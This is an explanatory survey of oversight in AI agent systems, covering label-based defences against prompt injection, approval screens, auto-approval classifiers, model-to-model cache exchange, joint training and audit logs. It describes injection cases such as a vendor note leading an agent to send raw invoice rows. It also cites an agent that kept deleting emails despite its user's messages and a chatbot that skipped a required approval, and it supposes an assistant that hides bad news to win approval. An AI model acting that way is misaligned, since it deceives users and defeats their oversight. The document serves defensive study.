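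Ordinary software checks the labels in FIDES before each tool call, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to write that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the model. They did not test FIDES, so their results do not show which system protects better. FIDES compares labels rather than contents, so its decision needs no model, but its permitted-flow rule can forbid a harmless message because the context contains a private record. FlowSeal can allow that message, but it relies on a model's judgement to do so.

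### What the guarantees assume

Costa and colleagues assume that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, which is not always true of tools from outside developers, as noted in the Model Context Protocol. Girrens and Wang tested a way to relax part of this assumption. The planning model invents the tools it needs without reading the real tools' descriptions, and the system then matches the invented tools to real ones. SPA completed only 14.1% of tasks in this mode, even without label checks, mostly because the matching failed.

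The labels must also be correct. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but it means no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field. Labels are harder to assign in a real mailbox. For example, an email's permitted readers may include people who received it later. Some systems might relabel a document as "trusted" after a program finds no injection in it, but then the protection is only as reliable as that program.

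The third requirement is a sound policy. CaMeL's separate policies for each tool can express finer distinctions than two labels can, but Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's security then depends on every policy being correct and complete. A policy can also be secure but useless. Dongol points out that software that denies every call passes the security test, so a proof of security needs to be accompanied by a separate measure of completed tasks.

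Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee does not cover ordinary mistakes. The assistant that received ten of forty emails would still send its incomplete summary, because no label is wrong. Hiding information can make such mistakes harder to notice. If the second model returns an empty summary, a planning model that sees only a variable name will send it anyway. Kolluri and colleagues therefore claim that labels can replace human approval only for security.

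### When less knowledge gives more control

Hiding the emails from the planning model reduces its control, because it can no longer adapt its steps to their contents. The user and the developer gain control, because the steps now depend on their instructions and not on a stranger's text. The conditional mutual information I(A;S|R) measures how much the sequence of steps S depends on the attacker's text A, given the user's request R. If the planning model receives nothing that depends on A, then I(A;S|R) = 0. If it receives one yes-or-no answer that depends on A, the value is at most 1 bit. Neither limit applies to the content the steps handle, such as the body of the summary.

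This gain requires that no single layer can both read untrusted text and act freely. The two-model pattern keeps untrusted text away from the layer that has the tools. A developer can also take tools away from a model once it reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that this protects an agent with a fixed plan if the software removes every tool an injection could use no later than the agent's first read of untrusted text, and never restores those tools. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the model's decision to obey an injection does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker cannot observe the timing of each step.

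It matters when the software removes a tool. Suppose an agent reads an email from an attacker and then looks up a private account number. If the software removes the sending tool only after the lookup, an injected call can send the number first. Removing the tool between the two steps is still too late to protect any other secrets already in the agent's memory. Removing it before the agent reads the email prevents both leaks, but then the agent cannot send a reply.

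Withholding text works best when the task does not need it. Kolluri and colleagues also tested agents that had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated websites where other users' posts contained injections. Hiding those posts stopped every attack without any approvals. It also usually increased the share of tasks completed, for example from 36.1% to 55.6% with GPT-4o on a copy of Reddit, because the injected text no longer distracted the model. Withholding text suits to-do lists and software projects much less, since the next step often depends on what the agent has just read.

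A planning model that cannot read the data still benefits from information about it. PRUDENTIA improved on FIDES by giving the planning model labels and policies, not more text. When Girrens and Wang split tasks over several requests, SPA's planning model received only descriptions of earlier results, yet it retrieved the right result in about 90% of cases where one was available, or 95% without the label checks. Without those checks, giving it the actual values raised the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 percentage points. In the Project X example, the planning model can do without the text of the emails, but it should still receive the number of results returned, ten of forty.

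## What can people see and steer through the user interface?

The person at the user interface also has to direct work without reading most of the data. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps on one request, and the user interface shows only some of them, usually in shortened form. As a result, the person may miss some mistakes and notice others too late.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025; first appeared 2023) divides the user's role into three parts: users specify the outcome they want, may influence how the system produces it, and judge the result. In traditional software, a user who presses the delete key chooses the operation directly, whereas a user who describes only an outcome leaves the system to choose the operations, so more information has to pass between user and system.

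### Specifying, steering and judging

*Specification* starts with the user's request, which seldom includes every detail. "Write a TODO app" leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. The system therefore needs to show the user its interpretation before it starts. In an example from Terry and colleagues, the assistant proposes an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items.

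Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also rarer than single-action requests and easier to compare with what the user had in mind.

*Process* covers how the system does the work. To influence it, a person has to learn about a step before it takes effect, and their response has to reach software that can stop that step. Summer Yue could see her agent deleting emails, but her messages did not stop it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a common arrangement in which the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file.

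Approval requests cover only part of what people want to steer. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

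*Evaluation* requires the result and evidence that the person can compare with the request. Coding agents usually provide a diff of the lines they added and removed, and 56% of the developers in the survey inspect it. The email assistant provided only a message that the summary was on its way.

### What an approval request leaves out

An approval request normally shows only the next tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that the text of a command often does not reveal its effects. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 incidents reported in that study. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and an uninformative prompt in 31, so a few involved both.

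Even an accurate description of the next step can miss a problem that arose earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The user would have to know where the file's contents came from to see that sending it breaks the totals-only rule.

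The action that runs may also differ from the one the person approved. Yang Wang calls this problem "approval laundering" in work cited by Hossain and colleagues. Their design ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient shown on the screen and checks again if any of them changes.

### How closely people read

A 97% approval rate for single requests doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because most requests are probably for harmless commands. Checking whether people notice a dangerous command would be a better test.

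Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people rather than the same people over time. The exact rate warrants caution because the testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and because Anthropic published the result in support of a change to its product.

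People's own accounts are more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About half (47.7%) said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges.

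Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions with the same care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Telling people about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

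Reducing the number of requests may not be enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The table shows how often people approved those seven actions when prompted.

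| How the software handled permissions | Requests per person | Approval of actions beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the actions the software asked them about. They saw only the actions covered by their own "ask" rules, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Some approvals may reflect a real preference, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Participants reported a similarly high sense of control under all three arrangements,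 so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to what the system lets through.

### Whether better descriptions change decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's stated rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
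|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original rule and a log of all events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's rule word for word, along with one statement that connects the pending action to its history. In the invoice example, the statement is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The person makes the judgement and can open the events behind the statement.

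Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the facts organised than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

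Better screens also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, reviewing 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the most effective screen. Few people would spend that long on a task they had delegated to save time. Unsafe requests are much rarer in practice than in the experiment, which makes it harder to stay alert.

A person who relies on a statement of consequences must also trust the software that writes it, which can be wrong. In the experiment, the statements were always correct. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations and did slightly worse on those that depended on earlier steps. A person who relies on the statement would probably approve many of the violations the software missed. Hossain and colleagues say a study with deliberately wrong statements is a necessary next step.

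### Judging finished work

A person could skip the individual steps and check the result instead. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had an error but still passed the checks in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

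Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed, but they corrected only 28 of the 71 errors that passed the checks. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A message that all checks have passed carries only one bit of information about what the checks cover, but participants often treated it as evidence about the whole task.

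A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the error, though these numbers are small. Time spent differed more clearly. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

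### Summaries and routing

Many products, including Codex, show people a summary of the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, developers would receive a summary written by a different model. If such a summary doesn't mention the user's constraint on budget figures, the reader cannot tell whether the agent forgot the constraint or the summary left it out. Even the full written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model computes.

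People still use these displays to find out what an agent did. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% said they check the reasoning trace, the logs or the sequence of steps, and 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what subagents were doing. A log written by the orchestration layer is better evidence than the agent's own account, because it records the calls that ran. But only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit agent actions.

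A product may also choose which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it told users that a router would select a fast model or a slower reasoning model for each request. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions took over once users reached their usage limit, so the same question could get a weaker answer later in the day. A user who does not know which model replied cannot tell whether to reword the question or ask for a stronger model.

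Some products also let a model answer approval requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, and only the browser's developer console showed that the call had skipped approval. Users could not turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool. Codex had a visible setting for automatic review, which was off by default. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

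In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic told users about a new setting in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. A classifier model labels each tool call as safe or risky. If it blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would get the same default.

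In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so combining the two would have blocked 943. Hurried human approval therefore adds almost nothing to such a classifier for plainly dangerous commands. But a classifier cannot enforce preferences that the user never stated, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

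### When models exchange internal states

Approval screens, summaries and logs depend on information that people can read, but some research systems remove the text that passes between models. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which it uses to generate its reply. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form a second model can use and merge it with the second model's own, so the first model no longer has to write a message.

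On question-answering benchmarks, this method was roughly 3 to 5% more accurate than exchanging text. It was also about twice as fast, because the models didn't have to write messages token by token. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper from later the same year, extended the idea to groups of agents and reported that they produced answers about four times as fast as with text.

The cache contains thousands of numbers for each token, so it can carry details that a short message would drop. But nobody can read it as they would read a brief, and software cannot search it for a missing fact or check whether it quotes the user's requirement correctly. Labels would still work, because software can track where a cache came from without understanding its contents. A person could also still read the final tool calls and check, for example, the recipient of an email. If the recipient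 were wrong, no message between the models would show where the error began. A developer could have the first model write an explanation as well, but that would give up some of the speed, and the second model would still be acting on the cache.

### When more detail helps

Extra detail gives people more control when it is relevant to the decision and arrives while they can still change the outcome. In the approval experiment, the user's original rule and the origin of a file met both conditions. Without such information, a person who approves actions has formal authority but little real authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change.

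The same detail becomes a burden at every step. A person who has to read a full history before each harmless search will soon stop reading, and the dangerous request will look like all the others. Software should therefore handle the cases that rules can settle and leave people the questions that depend on their intentions. Developers seem to want this division. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should also refer a case to a person when it lacks the evidence to decide, and state clearly what is missing.

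The email assistant could search the mailbox and look up the manager's address without asking for approval. Before sending the email, it should show one box with the recipient, the full text, the user's instruction to leave out the budget figures, and a note that the summary covers ten of forty emails.

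## Should the boundaries between layers be treated as places for alignment work?

Fixes at the boundaries between layers can be small changes to a program, such as adding a result count to a search tool or the text of an email to an approval box. Alignment research usually has the harder aim of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Some researchers think the boundaries belong in that research, while others think they distract from it. The disagreement is partly about words. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers have reached no consensus on what makes a topic count as AI safety. But where people stand also affects whether they look for a fix in the software, in the model or in how they train several parts together.

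### Boundaries between different goals

In 2022, Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague. They start from the *alignment interface*, which they define as the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a company and the AI it develops, or that company and a government. They claim that each boundary has its own alignment problem and that these problems probably interact strongly.

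Kulveit and colleagues think most research picks one boundary and assumes that the others can wait. For example, some researchers try to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and expect that AI to deal with politics afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the problems can be handled separately. An AI that was good at modelling and persuading people could serve its own user faithfully and still cause trouble in politics.

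They are also interested in agents made of other agents, such as a company and its employees. Game theory describes how agents at the same level cooperate, threaten and defect, but no comparable theory describes how a composite agent and its parts influence each other. A single person can also resemble a composite. In the group's toy model, a person consists of several parts with different wants and a rule, such as voting, that combines them, so "aligned with this person" can mean several things. For example, many participants in the permissions experiment described earlier told the software to ask before it acted, then approved most of its requests. An assistant would serve such a user differently depending on which choice it treated as the real preference.

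The group's definition excludes tools without goals. The staff directory in the email example has no goals, so its boundary with the model is not an alignment interface, even if the directory returns an out-of-date manager. Most of the boundaries in that example are like this. The clearest exceptions involve outsiders. The supplier wants its sales team to see the summary, and the developer of a tool server may want agents to choose its tools over a competitor's.

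A model that summarises an agent's history is harder to classify. It has no obvious purpose, but its training gives it tendencies that may not match the user's wishes. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that the boundaries between agents are partly a matter of description. A neural network with three layers can be described as one agent or as three that pass messages to each other, and the training process is the same either way. On this view, it matters which rewards change which part, because parts that learn from different rewards may come to pursue different things.

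### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI alignment for decades, objected in a comment on the announcement. He called the boundary between developers and a single AI "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal, and vastly qualitatively different" compared with every other boundary. He argued that an employee selling a laboratory's code to a foreign government is a terrible security problem, but that the skills needed to prevent it have nothing in common with those needed to build a very capable AI that does not destroy the world. He said the same about the skills needed to persuade governments. He worried that people who see no way forward on the hard problem switch to an easier one, then draw a diagram that makes the two look related.

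Kulveit replied that the disagreement came from different expectations about how AI will develop. He thought Yudkowsky expects a sharp jump from systems too weak to be dangerous to systems strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expects mostly continuous change, in which even the most powerful AI remains weaker than the rest of the world combined. Companies and governments would then have time to react, and AI systems would do some of the alignment research and some of the coordination between institutions. Under those conditions, the technical and political problems would be hard to separate. Another commenter, who shared Yudkowsky's reaction, did not think the disagreement was really about continuity.

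Neither Yudkowsky nor Kulveit was discussing tool calls or summaries, but Yudkowsky's objection applies directly inside a product, because a perfect summary of the history would not improve the goals of the model that reads it. Kulveit's reply depends on how institutions would behave over years, so it gives little reason to expect alignment problems between a model and its harness.

However, researchers can test the claim that problems interact by changing one part of a product and observing whether another behaves less safely. In Chen's compaction experiment, a model broke far more rules when it worked from another model's summaries than from its own. This is good evidence that the safety of one layer can depend on another, but not that the two layers had different goals.

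### Can a model be safe on its own?

A second dispute is about what a model can be expected to prevent. In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the recipient to a harmful web page or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any email of this kind, including legitimate marketing.

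This is a problem of missing information. If the request is the same whether or not the page is harmful, the context carries no information about the page's harmfulness, and the data processing inequality implies that the model's reply can't depend on it. Neither a more intelligent model nor a better-designed boundary inside the product would help, because the missing fact never enters the product, and the person who has it wants to keep it out.

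Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a model wrote the email. A company that hosts a model can also give another layer more information by having it examine an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests and reveal much more than any one of them.

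Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they expect it to apply less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also accept that some material, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented.

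Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with many of the essay's points but objected to its general rule. In his view, some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Deciding where to put each measure takes skill, and he thought blanket statements that rule out working on the model or on its surroundings were unhelpful.

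The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also write that aligning models is not useless. The evidence on prompt injection fits O'Keefe's position better. OpenAI trained a model on conflicting instructions, which made it much more resistant to human attackers without any change to the surrounding software. Some attacks still worked, so a developer would want a control outside the model as well.

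The phishing argument has also become somewhat weaker as models have become agents. An agent that builds the fake login page as well as the email has both in its context and can recognise the fraud. But a careful fraudster can give the two tasks to separate accounts, or to models from different companies. The boundary between user and model then fits Kulveit's definition well, because the fraudster and the model have different goals and the fraudster decides what information crosses it.

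### Training the parts together

If two models have to cooperate across a boundary, developers can train them as a unit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, developed a method for this called SysDPO. (They are not the team behind the compaction experiments described earlier.)

The motivating example is a request for three pictures of a cat that gets progressively angrier. GPT-4 writes three captions, and the image generator DALL-E draws a picture for each. In one run, the captions described a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat. The captions were in the right order and each picture matched its caption, but the pictures together did not show a clear progression. In another run, captions for a slightly annoyed, an angry and a furious cat worked well.

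Both models did their own jobs correctly in the failed run, so training each one separately on its own task would not reveal the problem. A preference about the combined result also does not translate into a preference about each model's output. A person can say which set of pictures is better, but cannot say which set of captions is better without knowing what pictures the image model will produce from them.

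A written caption is also a technical obstacle to training. Training normally works backwards from an error to calculate how each adjustable number contributed to it. That calculation cannot pass through the caption because words do not vary smoothly the way numbers do.

#### How SysDPO works

SysDPO represents the system as a directed graph without loops. Each node is a piece of data, such as the request, a caption or a picture, and each arrow shows which data a model used to produce the next piece. Suppose one model turns a request x into a draft y, and a second turns x and y into a final answer z. The probability that the system produces both is the product of two probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

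log p(y, z | x) = log p₁(y | x) + log p₂(z | x, y).

Training uses pairs of complete outputs, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l). For each output, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the system is to produce it now than before training. The aim is to make

−log σ(β(r_w − r_l))

as small as possible, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a fixed positive number. This is the formula of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a single model on people's preferences, applied to the whole system.

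The logarithm is a sum with a separate term for each model, so the software can adjust each model without passing gradients through the text between them. The models still influence each other's training because the same factor, σ(−β(r_w − r_l)), multiplies every adjustment. This factor shrinks as the two models together come to favour the preferred output, so if changes in one model have already solved the problem, training changes the other very little.

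The draft receives the same judgment as the final answer, so a poor draft that happened to lead to a good answer gets credit for it. Wang and colleagues note that the method benefits from training data with varied drafts, which presumably helps these errors cancel out. Most existing datasets contain no drafts. For these, a second version of SysDPO generates a few likely but different drafts during training and adds up the probability of reaching the final answer through each.

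Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited and sufficiently varied data and a neutral starting point, the method produces a perfectly aligned system. Their definition of "perfectly aligned" is

(people who prefer z to z′) / (people who prefer z′ to z) = (p(z | x) / p(z′ | x))^β.

If people prefer one answer to another by 3 to 1 and β is 0.5, a perfectly aligned system gives the first answer nine times as often as the second. This is a sensible target for matters of taste but a poor fit for constraints, such as a user's instruction not to send an email yet, because the system still gives the less popular answer 10% of the time if those are the only two.

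#### Results

In the first application, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote captions for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A program scored each picture for qualities such as brightness and compared whole sequences, so the "preferences" came from a formula, not from people. The table shows how often three pictures came out in the right order, which would happen by chance about 17% of the time.

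| Training | Sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Image model only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| None, but keeping the best of four attempts | 67% |
| Both models together | 73% |

Joint training gave the best result, but training the language model alone, with the same signal about the whole sequence, achieved 33 of the 41 percentage points. Generating four sequences and keeping the one with the highest score achieved 35 points without any training, but it takes four times as much work and needs the scoring program for every request. Training the image model alone gained little, as expected if bad captions limit what it can do.

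The second application used two Qwen models with 1.8 billion parameters each. One drafted an answer to a question, and the other revised it. GPT-4 Turbo compared the revised answers with the preferred answers in an existing dataset. The untrained pair won 12.8% of these comparisons, the pair trained separately won 16.6%, and the pair trained together won 19.8%. The difference between separate and joint training is more relevant to the dispute about boundaries, because both pairs were trained and only the kind of training differed. But the test had just 193 questions, so this difference amounts to about six questions and could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider when the trained pairs were compared directly with the untrained pair. The pair trained together won 66.4% of those comparisons, and the pair trained separately won 57.3%.

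Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs do not cover feedback loops or systems that choose their next component while running. Most agents do both, since the agent loop sends every tool result back to the model. Joint training also requires access to the models' internal parameters, which developers who rent a commercial model rarely have.

A more basic limit of joint training is that the training signal comes from final outputs. A person who compares two summaries of Project X might prefer the clearer one without knowing that both cover only ten of forty emails. Neither model would then learn to report the missing emails. Joint training can fix a problem at a boundary only if the problem is visible in the final output, or if the evaluator has more information than the user.

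### Promises from one layer to the next

Developers can also try to make each layer predictable enough that the others can be designed around it. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) proposes this for all of AI, which he divides into a ten-layer Alignment Control Stack. The lowest layers are the physical machines and their software, the middle ones include a model's training and behaviour, and the highest cover groups of AI systems and government policy. This reference's four layers would fit into a few of his.

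Each layer would control its own part and expose "contractable interface variables", which are quantities that the next layer can rely on. Perrier mentions three forms such a promise could take:

- a limit on how strongly a change in the input can affect the output;
- a description of every state the layer could reach;
- a probability that performance stays within a given range.

For the email assistant, the second might mean that a search tool always returns either all matches or a partial list with the total number of matches. The third might mean that compaction keeps each of the user's constraints with a probability of at least 99%. The designer of the next layer could then work out what else was needed. At present, few developers could honestly promise the 99% figure, because the share of constraints that survives compaction varies widely with the method and setting.

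Perrier gives a worked example with two layers. One adjusts a model's parameters during training, and the other observes a single noisy score of the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity. The first layer has to steer the parameters without seeing them. A standard result, the *separation principle*, states that in such a system one can design the best estimator of the hidden parameters and the best controller independently, and combining them is still optimal. When this principle holds, the boundary between the layers in effect needs no special attention.

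Those conditions are strict. The system must be linear, its noise must follow a bell curve, and its costs must be quadratic. Language models are not linear, and Perrier calls the example a toy. Without such a guarantee, two parts that each work well by their own standards can fail in combination, as happened with the cat pictures.

Perrier anticipates the objection that systems with billions of parameters are too complex for control theory. He replies that the theory has tools for uncertain systems and that even rough models can give useful bounds. A second objection is that a system optimised for a precise target may meet the target in a way that defeats its purpose. He answers that this problem affects any method based on optimisation. Both replies are reasonable defences of the research programme, but the paper does not derive a guarantee of this kind for any real language model.

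### Auditing what passes between components

Without such promises, developers can still check what crosses each boundary. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that current audits mostly don't do this. Some test a model or another component in isolation. Others test the finished application as a black box, which may reveal that something went wrong but not why.

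One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service reads the combined text and classifies it as a crisis, a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company files a formal report. Each component does something defensible with its input, but together they turn a moment of stress into a high-priority case.

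Different organisations may run the database, the classifier and the model. Each usually sees and controls only its own part, so nobody can see the whole sequence. Neumann and Singh conclude that auditors will miss some behaviour if they examine the parts one at a time. Their paper reviews existing audits and proposes research directions, but does not test the kind of audit it recommends.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tests this approach to boundaries within a single harness. It identifies eight points at which the harness moves information: reading tool results, assembling the context, compaction, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, undoing work and delegating. Each can fail by letting in unchecked content, losing something in a rewrite, or restoring an earlier state incompletely.

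The third kind of failure can occur when an agent abandons a line of work and the harness restores the old files and deletes the abandoned messages. The server that runs the model may still hold the key-value cache it built from those messages. In an experiment that the paper cites, the leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

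At each of the eight points, the proposed system logs the inputs and outputs, where they came from, which checks ran and who authorised the step. The agent cannot change this log. For example, the entry for compaction lists which of the user's constraints the summary kept. The paper compares this log with two common kinds, using 120 simulated runs with a planted fault and 120 without.

| What the log covers | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
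|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| A standard trace of the run | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All eight points, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All eight points, with further checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours the new log because the planted faults were the kinds it was designed to record. For example, a log that leaves out compaction can't reveal a constraint lost in compaction. The percentages therefore don't predict how many faults the system would find in a real product, and the paper calls for broader tests with live models. The difference between the last two rows is more informative. Ordinary code missed only the cases in which a summary paraphrased the text and dropped a constraint without dropping any name or number the code could search for. Recognising those cases required a model that could compare meanings.

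### Four cases

The table varies the model's goals and the quality of the boundary separately, which makes the positions easier to compare. A model has good goals if it tries to do what the user wants, and a boundary is good if it passes on all the relevant information the system has. A "better model" is a more capable one with the same goals. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

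| Goals | Boundary | Example of remaining harm | Better engineering? | Better model? | Joint training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | A fraudster obtains a harmless-looking email | Only outside the product | No | No |
| Good | Bad | The summary silently omits thirty emails | Yes | Sometimes | If the omission affects the training signal |
| Bad | Good | The summary hides bad news to win approval | Partly | No, possibly worse | Only with well-informed evaluators |
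| Bad | Bad | Nobody can tell whether the omission was deliberate | Partly, and the order matters | No, possibly worse | Unlikely |

**Good goals, good boundary.** Here the email assistant has the user's constraint and the total number of emails, and it uses both. It can still make ordinary mistakes, though a more capable model would make fewer. No improvement to the product removes the harm Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a user with bad intentions withholds the decisive fact.

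Most of the failures in earlier sections combine **good goals with a bad boundary**. If the search tool returned a total result count, almost any competent model could tell when results had been cut off. Without the count, a better model might suspect a limit when exactly ten results arrive and search again with narrower dates, but only if the tool allowed filtering by date. Joint training could teach a summarising model to keep constraints if each comparison between summaries took into account whether the agent later obeyed them. Storing the constraints separately achieves most of the benefit with much less effort.

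A good boundary may not stop an assistant that has bad goals. Suppose training rewarded the assistant whenever a user pressed "Allow", and it learned to write summaries that people approve instead of accurate ones. It has all forty emails and plays down the one that announces a late delivery. More information would not help, because the assistant is misusing the information it already has. The label rules of FIDES would not stop it either, because they guard against instructions in outside text and accept requests from a planning model that has read no outside text.

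Engineering can still limit the damage. An approval box that shows the exact text would let the user catch a forbidden budget figure, but not a misleading account of emails they haven't read. Joint training could make things worse if the people who compare summaries haven't read the emails either, because they may prefer the reassuring summary. The remedy is to change what the training rewards, which is alignment work in the usual sense. This is a very small version of the problem that Yudkowsky considers the only decisive one.

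The goals and the boundary can both be bad, as when the assistant seeks approval and the search tool hides thirty emails. If the late delivery is missing from the summary, the user cannot tell whether the assistant suppressed it or never received it. A record of what the search tool returned would show which happened.

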